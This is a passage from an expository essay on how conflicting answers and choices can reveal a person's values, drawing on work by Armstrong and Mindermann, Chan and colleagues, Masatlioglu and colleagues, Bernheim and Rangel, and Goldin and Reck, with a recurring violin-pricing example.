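Knowing this pattern helps when some answers are missing. Without the evening prices of 7.5 and 8.5, the average falls from 6 to 5.6 because fewer of the remaining ten prices come from the evening. Armstrong suggests giving evening answers more weight when there are fewer of them. If the observer averages the prices within each time of day and then averages those three figures, the result is 6 again. This adds the assumption that the person's morning, midday and evening judgements are equally good.

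The pattern also helps the observer interpret a single answer. If the person offers 7.5 in the evening for a plainly described violin, the observer can subtract 2 for the evening and add 1 for the missing word, which gives 6.5. After this correction, each of the twelve prices is within 0.5 of the average, while an uncorrected price can be as much as 3.5 away.

However, conflicting answers are no better than consistent ones for finding the person's price. If the person had said 6 every time, one answer would have been enough. The observer learns from the conflict that the word "handmade" raises the person's price by 2. That may be because they value handmade things, or because the word gives them a passing good feeling.

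### Measuring information about values

Answers carry information about a person's values if knowing the answers reduces uncertainty about those values, given a model of how values produce answers. Mutual information measures the average reduction:

*I*(*V*; *A*) = *H*(*V*) − *H*(*V* | *A*)

Here *V* stands for the person's values and *A* for their answers, together with the wording and timing of the questions. *H*(*V*) is the observer's uncertainty about *V* before hearing the answers, and *H*(*V* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. Two possibilities that seem equally likely to the observer amount to one bit of uncertainty, and four amount to two bits.

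Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the violin's buyer does or doesn't care about craftsmanship. The word "handmade" raises the price 90% of the time among people who care and 10% of the time among people who don't. Asking for a price with and without the word provides 0.53 bits of information on average, a little over half of the one bit the observer needs to know whether the buyer cares. A price that stays the same is as informative as one that rises, because it suggests that the buyer doesn't care.

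Now suppose the word raises the price 90% of the time in both groups. The observer can predict a rise reliably, but the mutual information is zero, because a rise is no more likely for people who care about craftsmanship than for people who don't. In Armstrong's terms, the pattern is non-random but not relevant.

An observer has to vary the wording of a question to learn anything from the choice of word. Comparing the two wordings can be informative whether or not the answers conflict.

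### Strength of preference from frequency

When someone faces the same choice many times, how often they change their answer can show how strongly they prefer one option. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score, and the gap between two scores sets the chance of choosing one over the other, along the same curve that Keswani and colleagues used for kidney patients. An observer can use the curve in reverse to find the gap between A's score, *a*, and B's score, *b*:

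*a* − *b* = ln(*P*(A over B) / *P*(B over A))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the fraction compares how often the person chooses A with how often they choose B.

If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, the gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If they choose B over C 90% of the time, the gap is 2.20, more than two and a half times as large. The two gaps add up to about 3.0, so the model predicts that the person will choose A over C about 95% of the time. The observer can check this prediction by asking the person to choose between A and C, a pair they haven't asked about yet.

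Someone who always chooses A over B and B over C reveals only how they rank the three options. They would make the same choices if they barely preferred A to B and detested C, or if they strongly preferred A to B but only slightly preferred B to C.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an extreme example. One option is worth nothing, and the other is worth a whole number of at least 1. A perfect chooser always takes the valuable option, so their choices reveal nothing about how much it is worth. Someone whose choices follow the curve takes it slightly more often with each step up in value, so an observer who knew the precise frequency could work out the value exactly.

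But estimating a frequency precisely takes a very large number of answers. If the valuable option is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty, and one answer provides only about 0.07 bits on average. If someone chooses A over B seven times out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in value between them still runs from about −0.4, which would mean they prefer B, to 2.1. With 70 choices out of 100, it narrows to between 0.4 and 1.3.

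Armstrong thought a real person could usefully give at most two answers, but even two reveal a little about how strong a preference is. The chance that they conflict is 50% if there is no gap between the options, 42% if the gap is 0.85, and 18% if it is 2.20. A conflict is 2.8 times as likely with no gap as with a gap of 2.20, while two matching answers favour the larger gap by a factor of only 1.6. Conflicting answers are therefore stronger evidence about how much the person cares, but they don't show which option the person prefers.

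These calculations assume that a person's chance of going against their preference depends only on the gap, and in the same way for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) discusses this assumption in the training of language models on people's comparisons of the models' outputs. The usual formula multiplies the gap by a number, β, which is higher for people who choose more consistently. Researchers typically use one fixed β, which treats every departure from a person's values as the same kind of noise, even if some departures come from a systematic bias.

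If β varies between choices, frequencies can give the wrong strengths of preference. Suppose the choice between B and C is easier to think about, so its β is 2, while β is 1 for the choice between A and B. The gap between B and C is then 1.10 instead of 2.20, so it is not much larger than the gap of 0.85 between A and B.

Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers raises a similar problem. The woman with six considerations for giving the Neanderthals rights and four against says yes 60% of the time if one comes to mind, 67% if three do and 74% if five do. The formula converts those frequencies into gaps of 0.41, 0.69 and 1.04, although her considerations are the same each time. If more of them come to mind on quiet afternoons because she has longer to think, an observer might wrongly conclude that she cares more about the tribe then.

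### Conflicts that reveal what someone noticed

A change of answer can also show which options a person considered. Suppose a survey offers the woman three policies for the Neanderthal tribe: citizenship, guardianship under a charity, and no contact. She chooses citizenship. In a version without guardianship, she chooses no contact. This looks odd, because removing an option she had rejected shouldn't make citizenship less attractive.

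*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that an observer can learn something from a reversal like this. The paper assumes that a person has a fixed ranking of the options but may not notice all of them, and always chooses the best of those they notice. It also assumes that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. Without some limit on what people might overlook, any choices would fit any ranking, because a person could have overlooked everything except the option they chose.

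Γ(*S*) is the set of options the person notices in a list *S*. The condition is that if *x* is not in Γ(*S*), then Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*). Someone who looks only at the first page of search results satisfies it, since removing a result from the second page leaves the first page unchanged.

Let *x* be citizenship, *y* guardianship and *z* no contact. The proof that the woman prefers citizenship to guardianship has three steps:

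1. Suppose she didn't notice *y* in the list {*x*, *y*, *z*}. Then removing it doesn't change what she notices, so Γ({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = Γ({*x*, *z*}).
2. She chooses the best option she notices, so she must make the same choice from both lists. But she chose *x* from the first and *z* from the second, so she did notice *y*.
3. She noticed *y* and chose *x*, so she prefers *x* to *y*.

The reversal doesn't show where the no-contact option belongs in her ranking. She might like it best and have overlooked it in the longer list, or she might like citizenship best and have overlooked that in the shorter one.

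If she had chosen citizenship from both lists, the observer would have learned nothing about her ranking, because she might have noticed only citizenship each time. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only reversals like hers, and chains of them, reveal a person's preferences. For example, if reversals show that someone prefers A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C.

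Chains of reversals can even show that a conclusion that seems obvious from the choices is wrong. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper likes tea best, then muesli, then honey, then cornflakes, but looks only in the first aisle of the shop, which holds two products. The shop puts cornflakes and honey there whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and tea goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

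When everything is in stock, the shopper buys honey. If the cornflakes run out, muesli replaces them and the shopper buys muesli. If the honey then runs out too, tea moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys tea. These choices show that the shopper prefers honey to cornflakes and muesli to honey. They must therefore prefer muesli to cornflakes, even though they never buy muesli when cornflakes are in stock. An observer who only counted purchases would wrongly conclude that the shopper prefers cornflakes to muesli.

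In practice, reversals may be too rare to reveal much. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2022) applied the method to data from an experiment with 45 pairs of options to rank. The method recovered no preferences for 63% of participants, and the ranking of only about one pair per person on average.

The results improved when Freer and Nosratabadi also assumed that people notice at least two options before choosing. They could then rank at least five pairs of options for everyone and nine on average. That was about a third of what they could have ranked by assuming that people notice everything. The extra assumption fitted the data well: of the participants whose choices fitted the original model, less than 1% made choices that conflicted with it.

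With this assumption, some consistent choices become informative too, but the woman's conflicting choices still reveal more. She must have noticed both options in the shorter list, so she prefers no contact to citizenship. Her switch to citizenship in the longer list shows that she prefers it to guardianship, which completes her ranking. If she had chosen citizenship both times, the observer would know only that she preferred it to no contact, because she might have overlooked guardianship in the longer list.

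Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can fail if the list of options affects what the person believes. For example, the word "guardianship" might suggest to the woman that Neanderthals struggle to look after themselves, and she may choose no contact in the shorter survey because nothing in it suggests this.

Random variation is another problem, because the proof assumes that a person notices the same options every time they see the same list. If the woman's answer varies from day to day, a single reversal may have nothing to do with guardianship. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) drops this assumption and lets what people notice vary by chance. The observer then needs to know how often she gives each answer. If she chose citizenship 60% of the time from the longer list and 45% from the shorter one, that would suggest she prefers citizenship to guardianship. This inference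 assumes that removing an option never makes her less likely to notice any particular set of the remaining options.

Some conflicts reveal outside influence. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, add prompts such as advertisements and recommendations to a model of this kind. In the model, some patterns of choice would be impossible if people's own habits alone determined what they noticed. An observer who sees such a pattern can conclude that it is partly due to the prompts, and can calculate the minimum share of the time that the prompts affected what the person considered. A survey that highlights one of its options could produce the same kind of conflict, and the observer would then learn about the survey's influence on the woman as well as about her preferences.

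### Limits on how much a person cares

When someone acts against their own plan, the conflict can put both a lower and an upper limit on how strong a preference is. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a simulated person who sets off for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. In their model, people give less weight to a reward the longer they must wait for it, and the drop is steepest at first. This can make someone prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

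A simplified version shows how the limits arise. Suppose a meal that is *d* minutes away feels worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. The doughnut shop is three minutes from the start, and the cafe is two minutes beyond it. Let *D* be the full value of a doughnut and *C* the full value of a meal at the cafe.

- At the start, the doughnut feels worth *D*/4 and the cafe *C*/6. The person heads for the cafe if *C* is more than 1.5 times *D*.
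- At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth *D* and the cafe *C*/3. The person goes in if *C* is less than 3 times *D*.

The person who gives in to temptation therefore values the cafe between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. Someone who walks past the shop and reaches the cafe reveals only that they value the cafe at least 3 times as much, and someone who sets out for the doughnut shop reveals only that they value it at most 1.5 times as much. In this case, conflicting behaviour gives both an upper and a lower limit, while consistent behaviour gives only one, provided the observer knows how quickly the person's interest in later rewards declines.

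Evans and colleagues also simulated a person who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the cafe trip to noise. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the first model, because chance could easily produce such a small majority.

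In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about agents who share a goal but differ in skill, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. If an observer knows how much worse, at most, a less skilled agent performs than the expert, that agent's choices can narrow down what the group values, but only when those choices differ from the expert's.

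The same logic could apply to two answers from one person. Suppose someone chooses A after careful thought and B in a hurry, and the observer knows that the careful answer is right and that a hurried answer is never more than 0.1 worse than the right one on some scale of value. Then A is better than B by at most 0.1. If the person had chosen A both times, the observer would have learned nothing more from the hurried answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this kind of result to groups in which nobody chooses perfectly. For questions about Neanderthals, the hard part would be finding out how large a mistake a hurried answer can be.

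### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues tested more broadly whether biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. They simulated people who each had a reward function, which works much like a utility function. A rational person calculates which actions will bring the highest total reward on average. Chan and colleagues altered this calculation to create eight kinds of irrational person, including some who were too optimistic, some who thought only a few steps ahead and some who made random mistakes.

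The first test used 20 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions in every state. Leaving any of three states could bring a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible sizes, making 64 possible reward functions. An observer program calculated the probability of each reward function from up to 30 steps taken by a simulated person. The program was given the person's exact bias and its strength.

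When observed for 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrational person revealed more about their values than the rational person did, if each bias was set to its most revealing strength. The exception was the person with a biased perception of gains and losses. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the irrational person revealed less than the rational one.

A second test, on a simulated frozen lake, shows how bias can help reveal what a person wants. The person stands on slippery ice beside a hole, with two prizes of different sizes in different directions. A rational person first moves away from the hole, whichever prize is larger, so that step doesn't reveal which one they want. An over-optimistic person ignores the danger and heads straight for the larger prize.

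Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to move into a lane with two slower cars while maintaining their speed. An observer trying to infer how much the driver cared about speed started with four possibilities, or two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars in all four cases, so their behavior revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behavior revealed about one bit.

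In each case, the bias helped because it made behaviour depend more on what the person wanted, but a biased person can still be consistent. The optimist on the ice, for example, could head for the larger prize every time. These simulations therefore support the idea that biased answers can be informative, but they don't show that conflicting answers are more informative than consistent ones.

The advantage also depends on understanding the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer that assumed people were rational apart from random mistakes. When people had a systematic bias, this observer could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its original guess. On the frozen lake, for instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small prize nearby because they haven't planned far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The observer wrongly concludes that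 they value the small prize nearly as much as the larger one.

A roughly correct model of the person's bias was often enough for an observer to avoid the worst mistakes. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed the person erred at random. An observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness also did better. But Chan and colleagues say that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model of their irrationality.

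*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) analyses a system that learns from a user with confirmation bias, who pays too little attention to bad experiences that contradict their beliefs. The system can settle on the worse of two options and recommend it forever, because the user's feedback keeps supporting it. Observing the user for longer doesn't solve the problem, but inserting a series of trials with no reward can separate the user's bias from what they value. The user's answers may be perfectly consistent before then, so consistency doesn't show that the system has understood the user.

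Chan and colleagues studied simulated people acting in artificial worlds, none of whom answered a question about a situation they had never considered. They point out that the result would be hard to test on real people, because researchers can't choose a person's biases and have no independent record of that person's values. Researchers could ask people to describe their values and compare the descriptions with what an observer inferred from their behaviour. But they would have to interpret those descriptions using their own assumptions about how people report their values. If the same mistaken assumption affected both the inference and the interpretation, the two could agree and still be wrong.

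## Why the pattern does not show which answer reflects the person's values

In the violin example, the word "handmade" raises the buyer's price by 2. At midday, their price averages 5 without the word and 7 with it. The violin is handmade either way, and at least two explanations fit:

- The buyer values craftsmanship, and the violin is worth 7 to them. They don't think about how it was made unless the description mentions it, so without the word they offer 2 too little.
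- The buyer doesn't value craftsmanship, and the violin is worth 5 to them. The word gives them a pleasant feeling, so when they read it they offer 2 too much.

The difference matters if a dealer asks 6 for the violin. Someone shopping on the buyer's behalf should accept if the buyer values craftsmanship, and refuse if they don't.

Collecting more prices won't help, because both explanations predict the same ones. An observer who learns a new set of prices should multiply their existing odds by

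*P*(prices | the buyer values craftsmanship) / *P*(prices | the word misleads the buyer)

This ratio is always 1, so an observer who starts with even odds will still have even odds after seeing a hundred more prices. In the earlier calculation, a price rise was evidence of whether the buyer cared only because the observer already knew how often the word affects people who care and people who don't. Nobody could work out those figures from prices without first knowing who cares.

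Asking the buyer to compare two violins may not help either. Suppose the violins look and sound alike, but one is handmade and the other is from a factory, and the buyer offers 2 more for the handmade one. The buyer may value craftsmanship, or the label may give them the same pleasant feeling as before. If an observer assumes that the feeling fades when people compare two violins, the higher offer suggests that the buyer values craftsmanship. But that assumption is about how the buyer's mind works, and the observer can't derive it from the prices.

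### Any behaviour fits any values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. Armstrong mentioned this result in his interview with the Future of Life Institute.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, according to what the person values. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's good reasoning, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

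The proof holds even if the observer knows the whole policy. In the violin example, the observer would know the buyer's price for every wording at every hour. In the Neanderthal example, the observer would know how the woman would reply to every question anyone could ask her first.

Even then, every reward function fits. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three particularly strange pairs, which in the violin case would be:

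- A buyer who values nothing. The reward is always 0, and the planner names the observed prices anyway.
- A perfectly rational buyer who wants only to name those prices. The reward is 1 for the price they name and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- A perfectly self-defeating buyer. The reward is −1 for the price they name and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

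Nobody would believe any of these descriptions, but the buyer's behaviour doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

An AI system also can't rule out high regret by choosing cautiously. Regret is the gap between the best result the system could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will give it at least half of the largest possible regret.

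### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often have several explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any planner and reward function that fit the person. Applying one to the other gives the person's policy, and this takes very little extra code. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
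2. It also takes very little code to build each of the three strange pairs from the policy.
3. So each strange pair is at most slightly more complex than any pair that fits, including a sensible one.

Suppose the shortest description of a sensible pair takes 1,000 bits, and the two conversions take 20 and 30 bits. The shortest description of each strange pair then takes at most 1,050 bits, because a program can build the strange pair from the description of the sensible one. If the sensible pair's shortest description took 800 bits instead, the limit for the strange pairs would fall to 850.

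Favoring the simpler description also does little to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Let −*R* reverse the sign of every reward in *R*, and let −*p* be a planner that reverses the signs back and then does what *p* would do. If *p* and *R* describe a buyer who loves craftsmanship and pursues it sensibly, −*p* and −*R* describe a buyer who hates craftsmanship and pursues what they hate. Both buyers behave identically, and their descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs. If one description is slightly shorter, that may be because of the programming language it is written in.

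None of this proves that the strange pairs are simpler than a sensible one. Under a common version of the simplicity preference, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a sensible pair that was 50 bits shorter would be far more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are in fact much more complex.

One of their reasons is that a sensible description must specify exactly how strong each bias is. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, it would have to explain why the arbitrary number affected offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found such disagreements about choices between gambles, and some participants changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side. A complete description has to include answers to these questions,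 which requires information that isn't in the behaviour.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the strange pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude those three but would allow mixtures of them, such as a buyer who values nothing in some situations and wants only to name the observed prices in the rest.

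### Looking for preferences inside the mind

A normative assumption is a premise about what counts as a person's values or as a reasonable way of acting on them. It can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so to agree, people must share some normative assumptions.

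Armstrong assumes that the judgements people make within their mental models are evidence of what they value. An example from the 2017 paper shows why it might help to look inside the mind. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can fold, or call and compare hands, and she calls.

Alice may call because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. These aims are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If we could see how Alice decides, we could check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

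The same approach might explain the violin prices. A buyer who values craftsmanship would have a mental model in which being handmade makes a violin better, other things equal. A buyer who just likes the word "handmade" wouldn't make that judgement, and would only feel more positive about the violin in general. Examining the buyer's mental states could show which explanation is right, which the prices can't do.

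This is difficult in practice because the observer has to know what the states in someone's brain represent. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that reading Alice's procedure works only if a quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels.

The assumption can also be wrong, and no brain scan would show it. Suppose the buyer sincerely judges that handmade violins are better, but only because of years of advertising. Armstrong's assumption counts that judgement as a partial preference. Someone who thinks advertising can give people preferences that aren't really their own might not count it, even if they agreed with Armstrong about everything in the buyer's brain.

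### Inferring values and biases together

Another response is to consider only a limited range of people. Evans and colleagues give their program a fixed list of possible people, who can differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they prefer earlier rewards, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how often they make random mistakes. The program calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed walk, and so infers preferences, beliefs and biases together.

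Suppose someone takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter one that passes a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding the doughnut shop because they know they would give in to temptation. They may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing that it was closed. Or they may have made a mistake. The program gives each explanation a probability, and observing further walks could help tell them apart. Someone who wanted noodles would have no reason to take the long route again once they knew the shop was closed, but someone avoiding doughnuts still would.

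This avoids the theorem because the list excludes most of the pairs that would fit. It includes nobody who tries to get as little as possible of what they value, which rules out the self-defeating buyer. The accuracy of the conclusions therefore depends on which pairs the list includes.

In the violin example, the observer's conclusion depends on which biases are on the list. Suppose the list includes a bias that makes any pleasant word raise a price by the same amount. The observer can test for it by describing the violin as "charming". If that also raises the price by 2, the bias can explain the effect of "handmade". If it makes no difference, the buyer probably values craftsmanship. But if the list allows each word to have its own effect on the buyer's mood, the response to "charming" is no evidence about "handmade", and either a bias or the buyer's values could explain the higher price.

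Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgement. They showed 120 people one of two walks, after earlier walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian cafe, and asked them to rate several explanations. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This suggests that some of the program's assumptions match those people ordinarily make about each other. The study can't show that those assumptions are true, because the walkers were imaginary and had no values to check the explanations against.

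### Choices that hold under every condition

An observer who doesn't want to guess at someone's biases can rely only on the choices that never change. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that economists use this approach to judge what makes people better off when their choices conflict. Under their rule, *x* is unambiguously better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

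To apply the rule, an observer must separate the options from the conditions under which someone chooses between them. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the choice. The violin would still be handmade if a friend bought it for the buyer, so being handmade is a feature of the option. When the buyer named a price and what they had just read are conditions of the choice.

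Suppose each of the twelve invented prices is the most the buyer would have paid on that occasion. They would always pay 2.5 and never more than 9.5. The rule therefore favours buying if the violin costs less than 2.5, and keeping the money if it costs more than 9.5. Between those prices, it doesn't rank the two options. At a price of 6, the buyer would accept on six occasions and refuse on six. At 3, they would accept on eleven and refuse on one, but the rule still doesn't rank the options because it doesn't take into account how often each choice occurs.

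As long as people choose something from every set of options, the rule at least never ranks options in a circle. Suppose *x* were unambiguously better than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *x*. A person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because a better one would always be available.

More answers can only widen the range. If the buyer once offered 1 while they had a headache, the lower limit would fall to 1, and no later price could raise it. The rule could therefore give very few verdicts if an observer applied it to Armstrong's whole map of hypothetical answers.

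The range becomes narrower if the observer excludes suspect conditions:

| Prices included | Always buys at or below | Never buys above |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Only those without "handmade" | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Only those with "handmade" | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Only midday, without "handmade" | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Only midday, with "handmade" | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Two observers could both decide to trust only midday prices and still disagree about whether to buy the violin for 6. One who distrusts answers given when the word is present would say no, while one who distrusts answers given when it is absent would say yes.

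Whoever decides which conditions are suspect can decide the result. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors prefer to be hit by a car. Where the evidence is weaker, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as provisionally suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can include it again and see what changes.

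By this standard, the prices given without the word "handmade" are suspect if the buyer didn't know how the violin was made. If they already knew, it is harder to say that they misunderstood anything, and the word may have changed only how they felt. When prices vary with the time of day, it is even harder to attribute the difference to a misunderstanding, because someone can understand a violin equally well in the morning and the evening.

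Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar disagreement about people who make one choice in advance and another when the moment comes. Some economists trust the earlier choice because it is free from temptation, and others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when they are about to get it. Choices alone can't settle the disagreement, and asking the person to pick one of the two only adds another choice, which is also made at a particular time and in a particular way.

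The rule can also be wrong when all the answers agree. If the buyer had wrongly believed all twelve times that a famous maker built the violin, every price might have been too high.

### People whose choice survives both defaults

Researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell who would have chosen differently under other conditions. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows that researchers can still learn something about a group.

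Suppose a company offers its employees a pension plan. Option A is to join and option B is to stay out. When the company enrols people unless they object, 70% end up with A. When people have to sign up, 40% do. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who sign up would also have stayed in the plan if the company had enrolled them. Similarly, the 30% who leave the plan would not have signed up. The workforce therefore divides into three groups:

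| Group | Choice when A is the default | Choice when B is the default | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently choose A | A | A | 40% |
| Consistently choose B | B | B | 30% |
| Follow the default | A | B | 30% |

Of the 70% who choose consistently, 57% choose A (40 divided by 70). Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to conclude that 57% of them prefer A:

1. The default doesn't affect which option anyone prefers.
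2. The employees who get one default are like those who get the other, as they would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. The default never pushes anyone towards the other option.

If employees see a plan's default as advice from the company, the default may change what they prefer. If the plan has hidden fees, some people may join it by mistake whether or not the default is to enroll them, so their consistent choice may not show what they prefer.

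The last assumption fails if some people reject whatever the company chooses for them. Suppose 35% of employees always choose A, 25% always choose B, 20% accept the default and 20% choose the option that isn't the default. Then 55% choose A whichever option is the default, so the default seems to have no effect. Yet if everyone in the last two groups prefers B, 65% of employees prefer B. As Goldin and Reck point out, most people may prefer one option even when most choose the other under every default that researchers observe.

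Even if all four assumptions hold, they don't establish what the people who follow the default prefer. The share of the workforce that prefers A could be anywhere from 40%, if none of these people do, to 70%, if all of them do. A majority of the workforce prefers A only if more than a third of these people do.

It would be risky to assume that people who follow the default are like everyone else. People with a strong preference are more likely to fill in a form to get what they want, so those who follow the default may care less or be busier. In real pension data, Goldin and Reck found a strong positive relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and their preference for enrolling. Employees who were likely to leave the company within two years were also more likely to prefer not to enrol.

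Researchers can adjust for differences like these if they can observe them. Suppose half the employees in the example will stay for years and half will soon leave:

| Employees | Consistently choose A | Consistently choose B | Follow the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Leaving soon | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Among consistent employees, 83% of those who are staying and 37.5% of those who are leaving choose A. If employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the consistent employees in their own half, about 60% of the whole workforce prefers A. That is higher than 57% because more of those who follow the default are staying. But the adjustment assumes that employees who follow the default don't differ from the rest in any other relevant way.

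Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily the default influences people. Suppose that when employees have more time to decide, 45% consistently choose A, 35% consistently choose B, and 20% still follow the default. If extra time makes people less likely to follow the default without changing their preferences, then the ten percentage points who stopped following it were evenly split between A and B. We therefore learn something about the preferences of people whose choices would otherwise have conflicted, but not about those of the 20% who still follow the default.

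The method could also apply to wording. In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other. If the four assumptions held for wording, 22% would consistently choose the certain programme, 28% would consistently choose the gamble, and 50% would change their choice with the wording. The share who really prefer the certain programme could then be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Even this range assumes that the wording gives people no information relevant to their choice, which is disputed.

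It is also doubtful that the wording of questions about Neanderthals would push everyone's answers in the same direction. The phrase "another species" might make some people less sympathetic to the tribe and others more protective of it. Even if the assumptions held, the method would be least informative about people like the woman, whose answer depends on the wording.

### Whether there is one preference to find

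There may be no true preference behind the contradictory answers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat conflicting choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that these economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists describe the shell in detail, including limited attention and fear of losses, but simply assume that the agent inside is rational.

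Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said whether they would sell it for each sum. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money. The typical student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. It is hard to see why receiving the mug first should more than double its value, but the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

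If two energy companies supply exactly the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, Infante and colleagues accept that the customer has made a mistake. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so the tariffs can be ranked regardless of how the customer sees them, but there is no such ranking for mugs and money, or for apples and chocolate bars.

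Full attention, complete information and perfect self-control may not settle which answer is right, although a defender of reconstructed preferences might say the right answer is the one a person would give with all three. A violin buyer could have them and still enjoy the thought of owning a violin more in the evening. With better reasoning, the buyer would see that their two prices conflict but not which one to change.

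According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), defenders of the approach have usually replied that they don't need an inner agent. An economist can describe what someone would choose if they knew more without claiming that a second chooser exists inside them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed version against this objection. Telling the buyer that the violin is handmade informs them without requiring anyone to imagine a flawless reasoner.

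A defender can also accept that some preferences depend on context, but then has to decide which contexts count. For example, they have to decide whether selling a mug is a genuinely different situation from choosing one.

These replies address the charge that economists must believe in a hidden agent, but they don't show that information will make conflicting answers agree. It might do so for the buyer who didn't know the violin was handmade. It is less likely to help the students with the mug, who were already familiar with mugs.

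This objection applies less to Armstrong's account than to most, because he accepts both of the woman's partial preferences and treats neither as a distorted version of the other. But he also wants to combine such preferences into a single utility function, which requires giving each one a weight. If she has no settled view of how much each should matter, an AI that picks the weights is making part of the decision for her.

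## Asking the person to resolve the conflict

If an AI can't tell which of the woman's answers to count, it could remind her that she said yes over dinner and no to the survey, and ask which answer she stands by. Researchers have tried this mainly with gambles, where it is easy to construct choices that conflict.

### Showing people their conflicts

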